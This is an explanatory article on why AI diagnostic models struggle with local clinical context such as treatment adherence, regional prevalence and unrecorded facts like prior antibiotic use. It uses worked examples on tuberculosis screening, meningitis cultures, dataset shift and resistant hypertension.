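# Why local clinical context is hard for AI diagnostic models to capture: treatment adherence, regional practices and disease presentation

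## What is local clinical context, and which decisions depend on it?

Local clinical context is the facts about a patient's life, a clinic or a community that change which diagnosis or treatment is right. Examples include whether a patient can pay for her tablets, which drugs a district hospital stocks, and what share of coughing patients in a town have tuberculosis. AI diagnostic models use images, health records or text to estimate what disease a person has or is likely to develop, but these data often lack such facts.

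A man with diabetes comes to a clinic with high blood sugar, and the doctor raises his dose, as the protocol for badly controlled diabetes directs. But the man has lost his health insurance and stopped buying the drug, so a larger dose does nothing for him. Saul Weiner, a physician at the University of Illinois at Chicago (UIC), described a case like this in a 2010 UIC podcast, *Physicians Perform Poorly When Patients Need Special Care*. He also described a patient who could no longer see well enough to inject insulin correctly, and another whose mind was failing and who no longer understood how to take the medicine. All three could have the same laboratory value, but the man without insurance needs a cheaper drug, and the patient with poor eyesight needs help with the injections. The doctor's mistake is hard to detect because, as *Implementation of a patient-collected audio recording audit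 & feedback quality improvement program* points out, a reviewer who saw only the medical record would conclude that the doctor had acted correctly.

### Three kinds of context

The lost insurance is part of the patient's own circumstances. Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2013), in *Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes*, defined this category as everything relevant to care that lies outside the patient's skin. They count dementia, itself a disease, as context for diabetes because it changes whether a patient takes her medicine. Weiner (2021), in *Contextualizing care*, divided patient context into twelve domains, including money, social support, competing responsibilities, emotional state and attitude towards doctors.

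A patient's circumstances differ from their preferences. A man may want insulin but be unable to pay for it, which is a different problem from disliking needles. *On paper it was a surgical success*, a 2026 interview study of Dutch specialists, distinguishes the two because a consultation designed to bring out what a patient wants often fails to reveal how the patient lives.

Local context also includes facts about the clinic and its region, such as the tests its laboratory can run, its formulary (the list of drugs it supplies), the treatment doctors there try first, and how much the staff write down. It also includes the community's pattern of disease, which covers how common an illness is, who gets it, and what symptoms people have when they arrive. A month-long cough is more likely to be tuberculosis in a city where the disease is common than in a place where doctors see one case a year.

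A model could get each of these kinds of context in a different way. A community's pattern of disease is an average, and local data can correct a wrong average. A formulary is a document that somebody could hand over. The lost insurance is a fact about one man, and if nobody wrote it down, somebody has to ask him, because more records from other people won't supply it.

Researchers often use "context" more loosely. *Context and general practitioner decision-making*, a review of antibiotic prescribing, notes that the field lacks a unifying definition. *Context factors in clinical decision-making*, a 2025 review, extracted 946 contextual factors from 84 articles, and many of these factors describe the physician, the physician's peers or the institution. A doctor's temperament may well affect what they prescribe, but it does not change what would be right for the patient, so it falls outside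 local clinical context as defined above.

### What the models take in

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label or a probability. Developers train it on many pictures that are already correctly labeled, usually by specialists or from later tests. Newswise's *Can Jack-of-All-Trades AI Reshape Medicine?* calls such models "narrow specialists", built for one or two tasks such as scanning mammograms for breast cancer or chest X-rays for lung disease. A classifier for retinal photographs might find diabetic damage in the uninsured man's eyes, but it has no input for the reason his blood sugar is high.

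Risk scores use items in the health record, such as age, laboratory values, past diagnoses and prescriptions, to estimate the probability of an event, for instance a hospital admission within the year. Developers fit them to past patients whose outcomes they know, and the choice of outcome matters a great deal. Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Context is all you need*, describe a score, applied to millions of people, whose developers used health costs as a stand-in for health needs. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on others who were equally ill, so the score understated Black patients' needs, although race was not among its inputs. For the man with diabetes, some records would at least contain a clue. The Veterans Affairs clinics that Weiner and Schwartz studied kept track of missed refills, and a score could use a missed refill as a sign that something had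 changed, but the record would still not include the reason.

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and answers in text. Developers first train it on very large amounts of general writing and then, in many cases, on a smaller set of examples for a particular task such as triage. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* warns that training mainly on written text may leave an LLM without the contextual knowledge that people in a consultation rely on. But unlike the usual image classifier or risk score, an LLM can use a mention of the lost insurance in the doctor's note, or question the patient if the note leaves it out. However, Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) cites experiments in which models performed worse when they had to ask follow-up questions, cope with incomplete information or revise a decision as details emerged. Those experiments date from 2025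 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

These types of model overlap, since multimodal models combine images, records and text. Multimodal models have more input, but they still lack any information that nobody recorded.

### Counting a model's mistakes

Doctors can judge a diagnostic model by the measures they already use for screening tests, a comparison that MDedge's *Using AI safely in the clinical setting* also makes. In a hypothetical example, two clinics use the same classifier to look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays, and each tests 1,000 people.

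| | Clinic where tuberculosis is common | Clinic where it is rare |
|---|---|---|
| People who have tuberculosis | 100 | 10 |
| Sick people flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Healthy people cleared | 810 | 891 |
| Healthy people flagged by mistake | 90 | 99 |
| Flagged people who are sick | 90 of 180 | 9 of 108 |

Prevalence is the share of a group who have the disease at a given time, which is 10% in one clinic and 1% in the other. Sensitivity, the share of sick people whom the test flags, is 90% in both (90 of 100 and 9 of 10). Specificity, the share of healthy people whom the test clears, is also 90% in both (810 of 900 and 891 of 990). A doctor looking at a flagged X-ray instead wants to know the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease. It is half in the clinic where tuberculosis is common and about one in twelve in the other.

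The general rule, with every quantity written as a fraction, is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

The software was the same in both clinics, but healthy people outnumbered the sick by much more in the second, so false positives far outnumbered true positives. The calculation holds sensitivity and specificity fixed to isolate the effect of prevalence. In practice they can also change, for example where patients seek care late and their lungs already show heavy damage.

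A model that returns a probability is well calibrated for a group if its predictions match how often the condition occurs in that group. For example, if it gives 100 patients a 20% risk of tuberculosis, about 20 of them should have it. If only 5 do, the model overstates the risk there, and its developers can recalibrate it by adjusting its outputs to match the local figures. Because calibration is measured across a group, a well-calibrated model can still be wrong about some of its members. A score that predicts hospital admission can be accurate for a hundred people with diabetes taken together but far too low for the few who have stopped buying their insulin.

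### From doctors' errors to models' errors

In his essay *Contextualizing medical decisions to individualize care* (2004), Weiner called the mistake in the diabetes case a "contextual error". A doctor makes this error by failing to consider relevant facts unique to the patient, and so compromising the care. Weiner reduced clinical decision making to one question, "What is the best next thing for this patient at this time?" *Evaluating physician performance at individualizing care* (2007), a pilot study, divided a doctor's work into two distinct skills, which are putting the patient's condition into a category to which research evidence applies and departing from the standard approach when the patient's circumstances require it. In *Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care* (2010), Weiner, Schwartz and Weaver measured contextual errors using actors who posed as patients.

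By 2021 Weiner had defined contextual error more strictly, as the use of a wrong plan to achieve an aim despite understanding both the patient's clinical state and the research. His example is "Ms. Davis", whose glycated haemoglobin, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, had risen to 9.0%. Her doctor increased her insulin, referred her for dietary counselling, checked her blood lipids and kidney function and arranged an eye examination. Quality auditors reviewed the note of that visit and found that it met the standard of care. At the next visit her reading was even higher. Another doctor asked why she was having trouble and learned that she was depressed and had been preoccupied for months with caring for her partner of thirty years, who had had a stroke. That doctor proposed respite care, an antidepressant and counselling, and her blood sugar began to fall.

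Weiner breaks the second doctor's work into four steps. The doctor notices a clue, which Weiner calls a contextual red flag, such as a rising laboratory value, a missed refill or a remark about a lost job. The doctor then asks about it, finds out whether some circumstance lies behind it, and changes the plan to fit. Doctors go wrong when they do not ask, or when they hear the answer and leave the plan as it was. Software that works from a finished record can detect the clue, but only a person or system in conversation with Ms. Davis can ask her about it.

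*One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025) applies the term "contextual error" to AI output that looks appropriate given the medical record but is flawed because context was missing or misunderstood. The article, which *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026 as *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts*, gives two common causes. Models trained in one hospital, region or population often do worse in another because the data differ, a problem known as dataset shift. Developers also train many models on general medical literature, benchmark questions or narrow tasks, which do not capture the complexity of ordinary care.

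Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with hypothetical cases, including one about medical specialty. A patient with a rare disease has neurological and lung symptoms, and sees a neurologist and a pulmonologist. Each considers the likely causes within their own field, and neither finds the single disorder behind both sets of symptoms. The authors expect a model trained on data from one specialty to be similarly narrow.

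Their geographical example is an international score of organ function. Patients with similar health profiles receive different scores because the model's calibration ignores regional differences in disease prevalence and care. They propose calibrating the score by region. That is sensible, but it can also give similar patients different scores, so whether a regional difference is an error depends on the reason for it. Gorenshtein and colleagues suggest asking whether the association would survive if discriminatory care disappeared and the legitimate medical or practical pathway remained. By that test, a model may use a patient's low income as a reason to discuss the price of a drug, but not missing insurance as a reason to order fewer tests. Their paper, too, is conceptual and reports no experiments.

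The socioeconomic case is closest to Weiner's. A patient arrives at an emergency department with severe symptoms after missing routine visits and not following up a referral to an oncologist. The clinician reminds the patient to make the appointment. But the patient may live far from the clinic, have no transport or childcare, or be unable to take time off work, and a reminder removes none of these obstacles. Li and colleagues suggest a chatbot that monitors symptoms at home and reports to the medical team. That might help, though the patient would still have to get to the oncologist.

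Li and colleagues use the term more broadly than Weiner does. Weiner's definition excludes cases in which the doctor misjudges the patient's clinical state, so it would not cover the two specialists who miss a rare disease. The broader usage is convenient for AI, where missing data can lead to a wrong diagnosis as easily as a wrong care plan, but figures for one kind of error should not be used for the other.

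The *Nature Medicine* article also contains no figures of its own. It is a perspective, a format in which researchers argue for a direction, in this case "context switching", where models adjust their reasoning to a new setting without retraining. Its cases make it plausible that AI makes contextual errors, but they don't show how often models in use make them.

### What the patient has, and what to do about it

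Context can change the diagnosis, the treatment, or both. The uninsured man's circumstances change how his doctor should manage his diabetes, but not the diagnosis. With the tuberculosis classifier, context affects the diagnosis itself. A flagged patient has an even chance of having the disease in one clinic but only a small chance in the other, so a doctor in the second clinic has more reason to confirm the result before starting treatment.

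Patterns of disease and personal circumstances can each affect both diagnosis and treatment. Li and colleagues mention isoniazid preventive therapy, a drug treatment that the World Health Organization recommends for people with HIV in places where tuberculosis is widespread, even if they have no active tuberculosis. The local burden of tuberculosis therefore determines the treatment of people whose diagnosis is not in doubt. Doctors still debate when to start the therapy because of worries about adherence, resistance and regional variation in risk. In Ms. Davis's case, a question about her home life led to an additional diagnosis of depression and also changed the treatment of her diabetes.

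A model can therefore diagnose a disease correctly and still recommend a plan that fails, so a high score on diagnostic questions is weak evidence that its plans will work. *Does management reasoning constitute the backbone of the clinical learning environment?* describes a similar gap in the training of doctors. Students learn to manage disease from research evidence that seldom includes the patient's circumstances. For example, a drug may have done well in trials, but a patient who cannot afford it will not take it on schedule.

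The two kinds of mistake are also found in different ways. A laboratory culture can show that a diagnosis of tuberculosis was wrong, and developers can then correct the label on that X-ray. The note from Ms. Davis's first care plan passed an audit despite the mistake, so a developer who used audited notes as examples of good care would train a model to raise her insulin.

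## Why does more medical data not solve the problem?

More records do make medical models better. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a family of models trained on the records of 118 million patients. The records came from health systems that use software from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic records. Comet takes a patient's history as a sequence of coded events, such as diagnoses, laboratory results and prescriptions, and generates many possible continuations. If a stroke occurs in 12 of 60 simulated futures, the predicted risk is 20%. Across 78 tasks, the largest version generally matched or beat models built for each task separately. Scores rose with model size and the amount of training, and on most tasks they had not levelled off.

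Despite these results, adding another 100 million patients to Comet's training data would not supply the context that its input leaves out. The input excludes doctors' notes and any care at a clinic outside the network. It includes drug orders but not whether patients took the drugs, so adherence is unrecorded too.

### An average over a fact nobody recorded

Call the record X, the disease Y and the unrecorded fact U. The rules of probability give

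P(Y | X) = the sum, over every possible u, of P(Y | X, u) × P(u | X).

The left side is the share of patients with record X who have the disease, and a model that uses only X can do no better than return that share. On the right, P(Y | X, u) is the risk for patients with that record and a particular circumstance u. P(u | X) is how common the circumstance is among patients with that record, and the model takes this weight from its training data.

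Doctors test for bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, by drawing fluid from the lower spine (a lumbar puncture) and having a laboratory try to grow bacteria from it. If nothing grows, the culture is negative and bacterial meningitis becomes less likely. But if the patient took antibiotics before coming to hospital, the drug may have stopped the bacteria from growing in the culture without curing the infection. Suppose that, among patients with the same record, including a negative culture, 30% of those who took antibiotics beforehand have the disease, compared with 5% of the others. The record does not show who took antibiotics.

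| | Training hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who took antibiotics | 10% | 60% |
| Their contribution to the average | 0.10 × 30% = 3% | 0.60 × 30% = 18% |
| Contribution of the others | 0.90 × 5% = 4.5% | 0.40 × 5% = 2% |
| Average risk | 7.5% | 20% |

A model from the training hospital predicts a 7.5% risk for every patient with this record, which is far too low at the second hospital. The second hospital could correct this with its own data. Outcomes from 400 such patients would let it estimate their average risk with a standard error of two percentage points, and four million patients would reduce the error to 0.02 points. The forecast would then be almost exactly 20%, although no patient there has a 20% risk. Each patient's risk is either 30% or 5%, and somebody has to ask about the antibiotics to find out which.

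### What antibiotics do to a culture

Giving antibiotics before a spinal puncture does make a negative culture less informative, but in a rich country the effect is probably smaller than the example suggests. *Community-acquired bacterial meningitis in Southern Sweden 2013–2023* (West, Carlander and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 244 episodes. Spinal fluid cultures were positive in 41 of 68 episodes (60.3%) when doctors did the puncture before giving antibiotics, and in 67 of 162 (41.4%) when they did it afterwards. Cultures therefore missed about 40% of cases without prior antibiotics and about 59% with them. If a patient's risk before the test was 20%, and cultures are almost never falsely positive, a negative result would lower it to about 9% without prior antibiotics and 13% with them, a much narrower gap than the 5% and 30% in the example.

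The Swedish comparison is also observational. Doctors may have treated the sickest patients first, and the treated group can include people who got their first dose in hospital, where staff would have charted it. The gap may be wider elsewhere. *Clinical utility of the FilmArray® meningitis/encephalitis panel in children* reports that 168 of 194 patients in southwestern Uganda had received antibiotics in the week before the puncture. A polymerase chain reaction (PCR) panel, which detects the genetic material of microbes, found bacteria in 24 samples, while culture found them in only three. Antibiotics could account for much of that difference, and poor culture technique or false positives from the panel for some of it. Forty-seven of the treated patients had received their antibiotics before admission, and the researchers had no reliable data on which drugs these were.

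The share of patients who arrive already treated varies from place to place, as the example assumes. In *Urine Antibiotic Activity in Patients Presenting to Hospitals in Laos*, Khennavong, Davone and colleagues (2011) tested whether patients' urine, collected before the hospital gave any antibiotics, stopped bacteria from growing on a plate. It did for 56.8% of patients with suspected infections of the central nervous system, close to the 60% in the hypothetical second hospital. In a study from Nepal, *Detection of Streptococcus pneumoniae, Neisseria meningitidis and Haemophilus influenzae*, about 20% of patients had received antibiotics before the puncture. The two studies measured prior treatment differently, so the true difference could be smaller.

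Hospitals often don't record the relevant information, such as whether a patient has already taken antibiotics. *Etiology of Bacterial Meningitis Among Children &lt;5 Years Old in Côte d’Ivoire* covers 2,762 suspected cases. Families reported earlier antibiotic use in 6.3% of them, and it was unknown in 52.6%. A model trained on those records would lack this information for more than half of the children.

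Antibiotics can also introduce errors into the outcomes a model learns from. Of the 244 Swedish episodes, only 108 had a positive culture of the spinal fluid. West and colleagues identified the others by PCR, by an antigen test or from the clinical picture. A developer who counted only culture-positive patients as sick would train the model on data that wrongly labelled more than half of these patients as not having meningitis, and a larger dataset labelled the same way would contain more of these errors. The second hospital can therefore correct 7.5% to 20% only if it uses something better than the culture to judge who was sick.

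### The cost of the missing fact

Log loss is a standard way to score a probability forecast. The penalty for each patient is the logarithm of one divided by the probability that the model gave to the outcome. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is measured in bits. A 20% forecast of disease is penalized 2.32 bits if the patient has the disease and 0.32 bits if not, so confident mistakes receive large penalties.

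The best model without U still has a higher average loss than the best model with it, and the difference equals a quantity called conditional mutual information:

I(Y; U | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, U).

H is entropy, the uncertainty about the disease that remains once the items after the bar are known. The difference is therefore how much information U adds about Y for someone who has already read the record. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) prove in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* that, with three or more possible outcomes, this is the only measure of the benefit of extra information, apart from rescaling, that meets a basic consistency requirement. With two outcomes, sick or not sick, other measures also meet it, so the bit is only a convenient unit here.

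At the second hospital, the entropy of the 20% risk is 0.722 bits. The two groups' risks of 30% and 5% have entropies of 0.881 and 0.286 bits, which average 0.643 when weighted by the groups' 60% and 40% shares of patients. The unavoidable loss for patients with this record is therefore 0.722 − 0.643, or about 0.08 bits per patient. The full quantity is the average of such figures over every possible record. The same calculation gives about 0.04 bits at the training hospital, so a developer who measured the loss from the missing fact there would underestimate the loss at the second hospital by about half.

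Such small numbers are hard to interpret, so suppose the second hospital sees 1,000 of these patients and its doctors continue treatment whenever the risk is above 10%.

| Forecast | Average log loss | Patients with meningitis left untreated | Patients without it treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% for everyone | 0.84 bits | 200 | 0 |
| 20% for everyone | 0.72 bits | 0 | 800 |
| 30% or 5%, after asking | 0.64 bits | 20 | 420 |

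Local data save about 0.12 bits, and asking saves another 0.08. The corrected average leads doctors to treat everyone, which is safer than treating no one but gives 800 people a course of antibiotics they do not need. Asking cuts that number almost in half but misses 20 cases. A 10% threshold implies that a doctor would accept nine unnecessary courses to treat one real case, and by that standard asking is the best of the three options.

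Doctors disagree about what to do when a patient with suspected bacterial meningitis has a negative spinal fluid test. In *Diagnosis and Management of Bacterial Meningitis by Pediatric Residents in Sudan*, a survey of 283 trainees, 42% said they kept the diagnosis and completed the treatment, 39% said they stopped the antibiotics, and 19% said they watched the patient without antibiotics before deciding.

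### Three failures, and the shifts behind them

A model can give a bad answer about the patient at the second hospital in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

The model's input may lack a fact needed for the diagnosis, such as whether the patient takes the prescribed medication. This gap exists even at the training hospital, where the data match perfectly, so moving the model to another hospital does not cause it. Clinicians have to get the missing fact by asking the patient or measuring it.

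A model may also apply assumptions from another place, even though its training covered the relevant medicine. An LLM might explain correctly that antibiotics suppress cultures, and still interpret a negative culture from Laos as though patients there rarely took antibiotics beforehand. Li and colleagues define context switching as the flexible use of existing knowledge rather than the acquisition of new knowledge, so it would address this failure. Telling the model how often patients in Laos take antibiotics before a culture may be enough to correct the error.

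The training data may also lack the local form of a disease, leaving the model with nothing suitable to apply. Comet's developers, for example, excluded children. In southern Sweden, *Streptococcus agalactiae* caused 20 of the 29 episodes of meningitis in babies under three months, but only four of the 215 in older patients. A model trained only on adults would have almost no examples of the most common cause in these babies. The same gap can exist between regions. To fill it, developers need new cases with reliable diagnoses.

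Statisticians classify dataset shift by which probability changes. In covariate shift, the mix of records changes but the risk for a given record stays the same, as when a hospital sees older patients. In concept shift, the risk for a given record changes. *DeepJoint* (2022) defines label shift as a change in how common the outcome is, which describes the difference between the two clinics that used the same tuberculosis classifier.

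The meningitis example is concept shift, even though the biology is identical at both hospitals. At each hospital, the risk is 30% with antibiotics and 5% without them, and only the share of treated patients differs. Because the model has no input for antibiotics, the risk for the same record changes from 7.5% to 20%. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), which studies cancer recurrence after treatment, says that concept shift can occur when an unobserved prognostic factor is more common in one group of patients than in another.

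*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of dataset shift, because nothing in the training data reveals the change, and a model needs further learning, possibly from new labelled examples, to adapt. Sometimes recording additional variables can also solve the problem. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) describe a model that predicts whether people have jobs. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% in Maryland. If people with the same recorded characteristics have different chances of employment in the two states, Cai and colleagues suggest either collecting enough data in Maryland to train a new model or finding additional variables that make the relationship between characteristics and employment stable across both. The answer to a question about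 antibiotics is such a variable. Once it is recorded, patients with the same record have the same risk at both hospitals, and the concept shift becomes a covariate shift, which is easier to handle.

An unfamiliar form of the disease usually appears as an extreme covariate shift, with records unlike any in training. Cai and colleagues recommend collecting such cases and retraining the model. But if the unfamiliar form produces a record that looks familiar, this is again concept shift, because the same record now carries a different risk.

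Hospitals also differ in what they measure and write down. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) treats this as a separate problem, in which the patients and their diseases stay the same but the observations change. Suppose one hospital always records earlier antibiotics and another records them only when a relative mentions them. A blank at the first hospital means the patient took none, but at the second it is only weak evidence of that.

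In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, argues that models based only on biology should work everywhere, while nobody should expect a model of hospital readmissions to work the same way in Palo Alto and Mumbai. This rule of thumb is useful, but a spinal fluid culture does not fit neatly into either category. It is a biological test, yet whether anything grows depends partly on whether local pharmacies sell antibiotics without a prescription, as pharmacies in Laos widely did at the time of Khennavong and colleagues' study.

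### Can a large model infer the missing fact?

The best objection is that nobody needs to record U if it leaves traces in X. A large model might detect combinations of small clues that a doctor would overlook, and more data would help because a model needs many patients to learn weak signals.

Other patient data can hint at earlier antibiotic treatment. In the Lao hospitals, antibiotic activity was more common in the urine of children than of adults (68.2% against 33.5%) and of patients with fever than of those without (51.3% against 32.0%), so age and temperature help predict earlier treatment. Antibiotics also change the spinal fluid. *Effect of antibiotic pretreatment on cerebrospinal fluid profiles of children* (Nigrovic, Malley and colleagues, 2008) reviewed 245 children with confirmed or probable bacterial meningitis. After at least 12 hours of antibiotics, the median glucose was 48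 mg/dL, against 29 in the other children, and the median protein was 121 mg/dL, against 178. White-cell counts were not significantly associated with the length of treatment.

When U correlates with X, the forecast moves towards the rate for the patient's actual group and the unavoidable loss shrinks. If the record determined U completely, the loss would be zero. But suppose that some pattern in the record appears in 80% of the patients who took antibiotics and 20% of those who did not, and tells the model nothing else about the disease. At the second hospital, the forecast would become about 26% for patients with the pattern and 12% for those without it. The loss would fall from 0.08 bits to 0.05, so even this fairly strong clue would recover less than a third of what asking the patients would.

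Real clues to treatment can also be misleading. Bacterial meningitis lowers the glucose in spinal fluid and raises the protein, and antibiotics push both back towards normal. Nigrovic and colleagues could attribute this shift to treatment because the children in their study had the disease. In a patient with only suspected bacterial meningitis, near-normal values may mean that the disease has been treated or that the patient never had it.

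A model cannot infer U where no clue exists. Two children of the same age from the same district may have identical records even though only one had leftover tablets at home. The model receives the same input for both and therefore computes the same risk, however many parameters it has. A clue can also become less reliable when the model is used elsewhere. If patients at the training hospital mostly got their early antibiotics from a referring clinic, a referral letter is a good clue there but a poor one where people buy the drugs from a shop.

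Comet's results do not show how well inference from traces would work after such a move. Waxler and colleagues tested the model on a randomly held-out 10% of patients, drawn from the same pool of health systems as the training patients. They left the evaluation of performance within particular subgroups to later work.

Asking patients whether they have taken antibiotics also has limits. In northern Uganda, Ocan, Manabe and colleagues (2015), in *Prevalence and predictors of prior antibacterial use among patients presenting to hospitals*, found antibacterial activity in the urine of 16 of the 85 patients who said they had taken no such drugs. In *Antibiotic use and prescription and its effects on Enterobacteriaceae in the gut*, a study of children with mild respiratory infections in Ho Chi Minh City, 40.5% of parents did not know whether their child had taken antibiotics in the previous two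 days. Khennavong and colleagues suggest that such gaps arise in Laos partly because shops often sold loose pills in small unlabelled bags. A patient's answer is therefore imperfect evidence of antibiotic use, though it is usually better evidence than the rest of the record, and a urine test can improve on it.

A different test can also make the missing fact matter less. Reckart, Aguilera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Antibiotic Therapy Affect Multiplex PCR Results in Community-Acquired Bacterial Meningitis?*, studied patients at 15 hospitals around Houston. PCR was positive in all 47 who had bacterial meningitis, most of whom had received antibiotics before the puncture, while culture was positive in only 18. The perfect PCR result is inflated because a positive PCR was one of the ways to qualify as a case, and one of the researchers had funding from the test's manufacturer. In the Swedish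 study, which also counted patients diagnosed on clinical grounds, PCR was positive in 169 of the 217 episodes in which doctors ordered it.

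## How does adherence change the right diagnosis and treatment?

At every visit, a doctor treating a long-term illness needs to know which drugs the patient has taken. If a patient on treatment has high blood pressure, the doctor has to decide whether the drug has failed or the patient has stopped taking it. The answer depends on adherence, which is how closely a patient follows the agreed treatment or plan, but most records show only what the doctor ordered.

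### From prescription to tablet

A blood pressure drug works only if the patient buys it and takes it, and patients with a chronic disease have to keep doing both for years. Bashir, Salad and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence approaches to predicting treatment non-adherence in chronic diseases*, estimate that about 20% of patients with a new prescription never start the drug. Others buy the first box and never return for more, or collect every box but don't take the tablets. All of these patients can have the same prescription list as a patient who never misses a dose.

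An LLM that reads such a list can assume that the patient took everything prescribed. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b review the coded records of 277 patients in north-west England, and a clinician graded the results. One of the model's mistakes was to treat prescriptions as proof of what patients had taken, even when there was evidence to the contrary. More often, in 42 patients, it recommended a change when it should first have looked for more information, for example by checking whether an old entry was still current. The model could not ask anyone, and it did not have the doctors' notes.

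Clinical notes contain some information about adherence that the prescription list leaves out. Liang, Suresh and Chen (2025), in *Revealing Treatment Non-Adherence Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Using Large Language Models*, used GPT-4o to search the notes of 3,623 patients with hypertension at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), for signs that they had not taken a drug as prescribed at an earlier visit. The model found such signs in 786 patients (21.7%). Most had missed the treatment, and 30% had taken a different dose. Physicians checked 100 of the model's answers and agreed with 92. The true share is probably higher than 21.7%, because doctors can record missed tablets only if they ask about them or the patient mentions them.

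Researchers have several ways to measure adherence more directly, and each captures something slightly different.

| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | What the patient remembers and will admit | Patients forget, or want to please the doctor |
| Refill records | How many days' supply the patient collected | The patient may not take the tablets, or may get them elsewhere |
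| Electronic caps | When somebody opened the bottle | Opening a bottle is not the same as taking a dose |
| Drug assays | Whether the drug is in the blood or urine | A few recent doses can hide weeks of missed ones |

Refill records usually yield a proportion of days covered, the number of days' supply divided by the number of days in the period. A patient who collects 270 days' worth of tablets in a year scores 74%, and many studies would call her non-adherent because their threshold is 80%. A patient who collects every box but takes only half the tablets still scores 100%. Refill data can also underestimate adherence. *Identifying Risk of Viral Failure in Treated HIV-Infected Patients* points out that they miss drugs from free samples, relatives or other pharmacies, and that the most vulnerable patients may rely on these.

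Assay results are the hardest for patients to fake, but they depend on how the body handles each drug. *Evaluation of the dose-related concentration approach in therapeutic drug monitoring* gives the example of hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic that can still be detectable when a patient takes it irregularly. Drugs that leave the body mainly as breakdown products can cause the opposite error, where patients who take the drug appear not to. In *Benefit of serum drug monitoring complementing urine analysis to assess adherence*, three of ten urine samples showed no lercanidipine, a blood pressure drug, and a laboratory relying on urine alone would have classified those patients as non-adherent. Another patient had very little amlodipine in the blood, a problem that a test only for the drug's presence would have missed.

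The measures also agree poorly with one another. *Adherence evaluation of endocrine treatment in breast cancer* compared self-reports, physicians' ratings, refills and blood levels, and found correlations between 0.19 and 0.37. The highest was between physicians' ratings and patients' reports, probably because physicians base their ratings largely on what patients tell them. A model trained to predict one of these measures would therefore predict the others poorly.

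### How many patients miss their drugs, and why

Bashir and colleagues repeat the usual estimate that 40% to 50% of patients with chronic diseases in rich countries do not take their medicines as prescribed. Adherence varies greatly by disease. *Artificial intelligence–based chatbots to enhance medication adherence*, a review from July 2026, cites meta-analyses that put it at 27% to 40% for hypertension, 55.4% for diabetes and 75% for cancer.

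Measured adherence varies just as much by method. *Monitoring antihypertensive drug concentrations to determine nonadherence in hypertensive patients* measured drugs in the blood and found an adherence rate of 78.2%, about double the highest of the pooled figures. *Medication Adherence Measurement in Chronic Diseases* found a mean adherence of 54% in studies using questionnaires, 60% in those using refills and about 70% in those using electronic monitoring. This order is surprising, because one would expect patients to overstate their adherence on questionnaires. But the studies covered different people, and patients who agree to use a monitored bottle may be unusually careful, or may become so because they know about the monitor.

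Figures on cost are scarcer, and some of the best known are old. Choudhry, Avorn and colleagues (2011), in *Full Coverage for Preventive Medications after Myocardial Infarction*, cite a finding that a third of Americans reported leaving a prescription unfilled or cutting a dose in the past year because of cost. *Medication adherence in Jordanian patients with multimorbidity*, a more recent survey of 405 outpatients with several chronic conditions, found that 52.8% said they skipped doses because of cost, compared with 43.7% who blamed forgetfulness. Cost also led 40.0% to avoid refills, by their own account.

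The reasons looked quite different in San Francisco. Liang and colleagues could group 164 notes by the reason for non-adherence: 59.8% concerned side effects, 17.7% forgetfulness, 11.6% a lost drug or the need for a refill, and 11% a failure to pick the drug up. Cost did not emerge as a separate group, but it may still have mattered, because some of the patients who never went to the pharmacy may have been unable to pay, and their doctors may not have asked. Even so, a model trained on these notes would associate non-adherence with side effects such as dizziness and headaches, which would often be the wrong explanation in Jordan.

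### Blood pressure that does not respond

Doctors call hypertension resistant when blood pressure stays above target despite adequate doses of at least three kinds of drug, usually including a diuretic. They call it apparent resistance until they have ruled out simpler explanations, such as faulty measurement, another medicine that raises blood pressure, or tablets the patient is not taking. True resistance can justify a fourth drug, a search for a hormonal cause or a procedure on the kidney nerves, but none of these is the right response when the patient is not taking the drugs already prescribed.

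The diagnosis depends on local adherence, just as the meaning of a flagged X-ray depends on how common tuberculosis is. Suppose that blood pressure is uncontrolled in 80% of patients who do not take their tablets and in 20% of those who do. In a clinic where 30% do not take them, 1,000 patients include 300 non-takers, of whom 240 are uncontrolled, and 700 takers, of whom 140 are uncontrolled. The probability that a patient with uncontrolled blood pressure is a non-taker is therefore 240/380, or 63%. Where only 10% do not take their tablets, the figures are 80 and 180, and the probability is 31%. Takers and non-takers are equally likely among uncontrolled patients when 20% do not take their tablets, which is close to the share that Liang and colleagues found in the UCSF notes.

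A model can correct q with local data, but that only shows which explanation is more common. In the clinic with the 63% figure, always assuming non-adherence would be wrong for 140 of the 380 uncontrolled patients, who would get a talk about taking their tablets when they needed a better drug. Always adding a drug would be wrong for the other 240, and could be dangerous later if, for instance, one of them went into hospital and the nurses gave them every drug on their list.

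Many patients with apparently resistant hypertension are not taking their drugs as prescribed, but the exact share is uncertain. *Resistant hypertension*, a consensus document from the Korean Society of Hypertension, cites a meta-analysis of 42 studies and 71,353 people that found non-adherence in 37%. The average was 20% in studies using indirect measures, such as questionnaires, pill counts and refills, and 46% in those using direct measures, such as drug assays or watching patients take each dose. *Rethinking Resistant Hypertension* cites another review that found 25% by indirect and 44% by direct measures. In both reviews, results from individual studies ranged from 3% to 86%.

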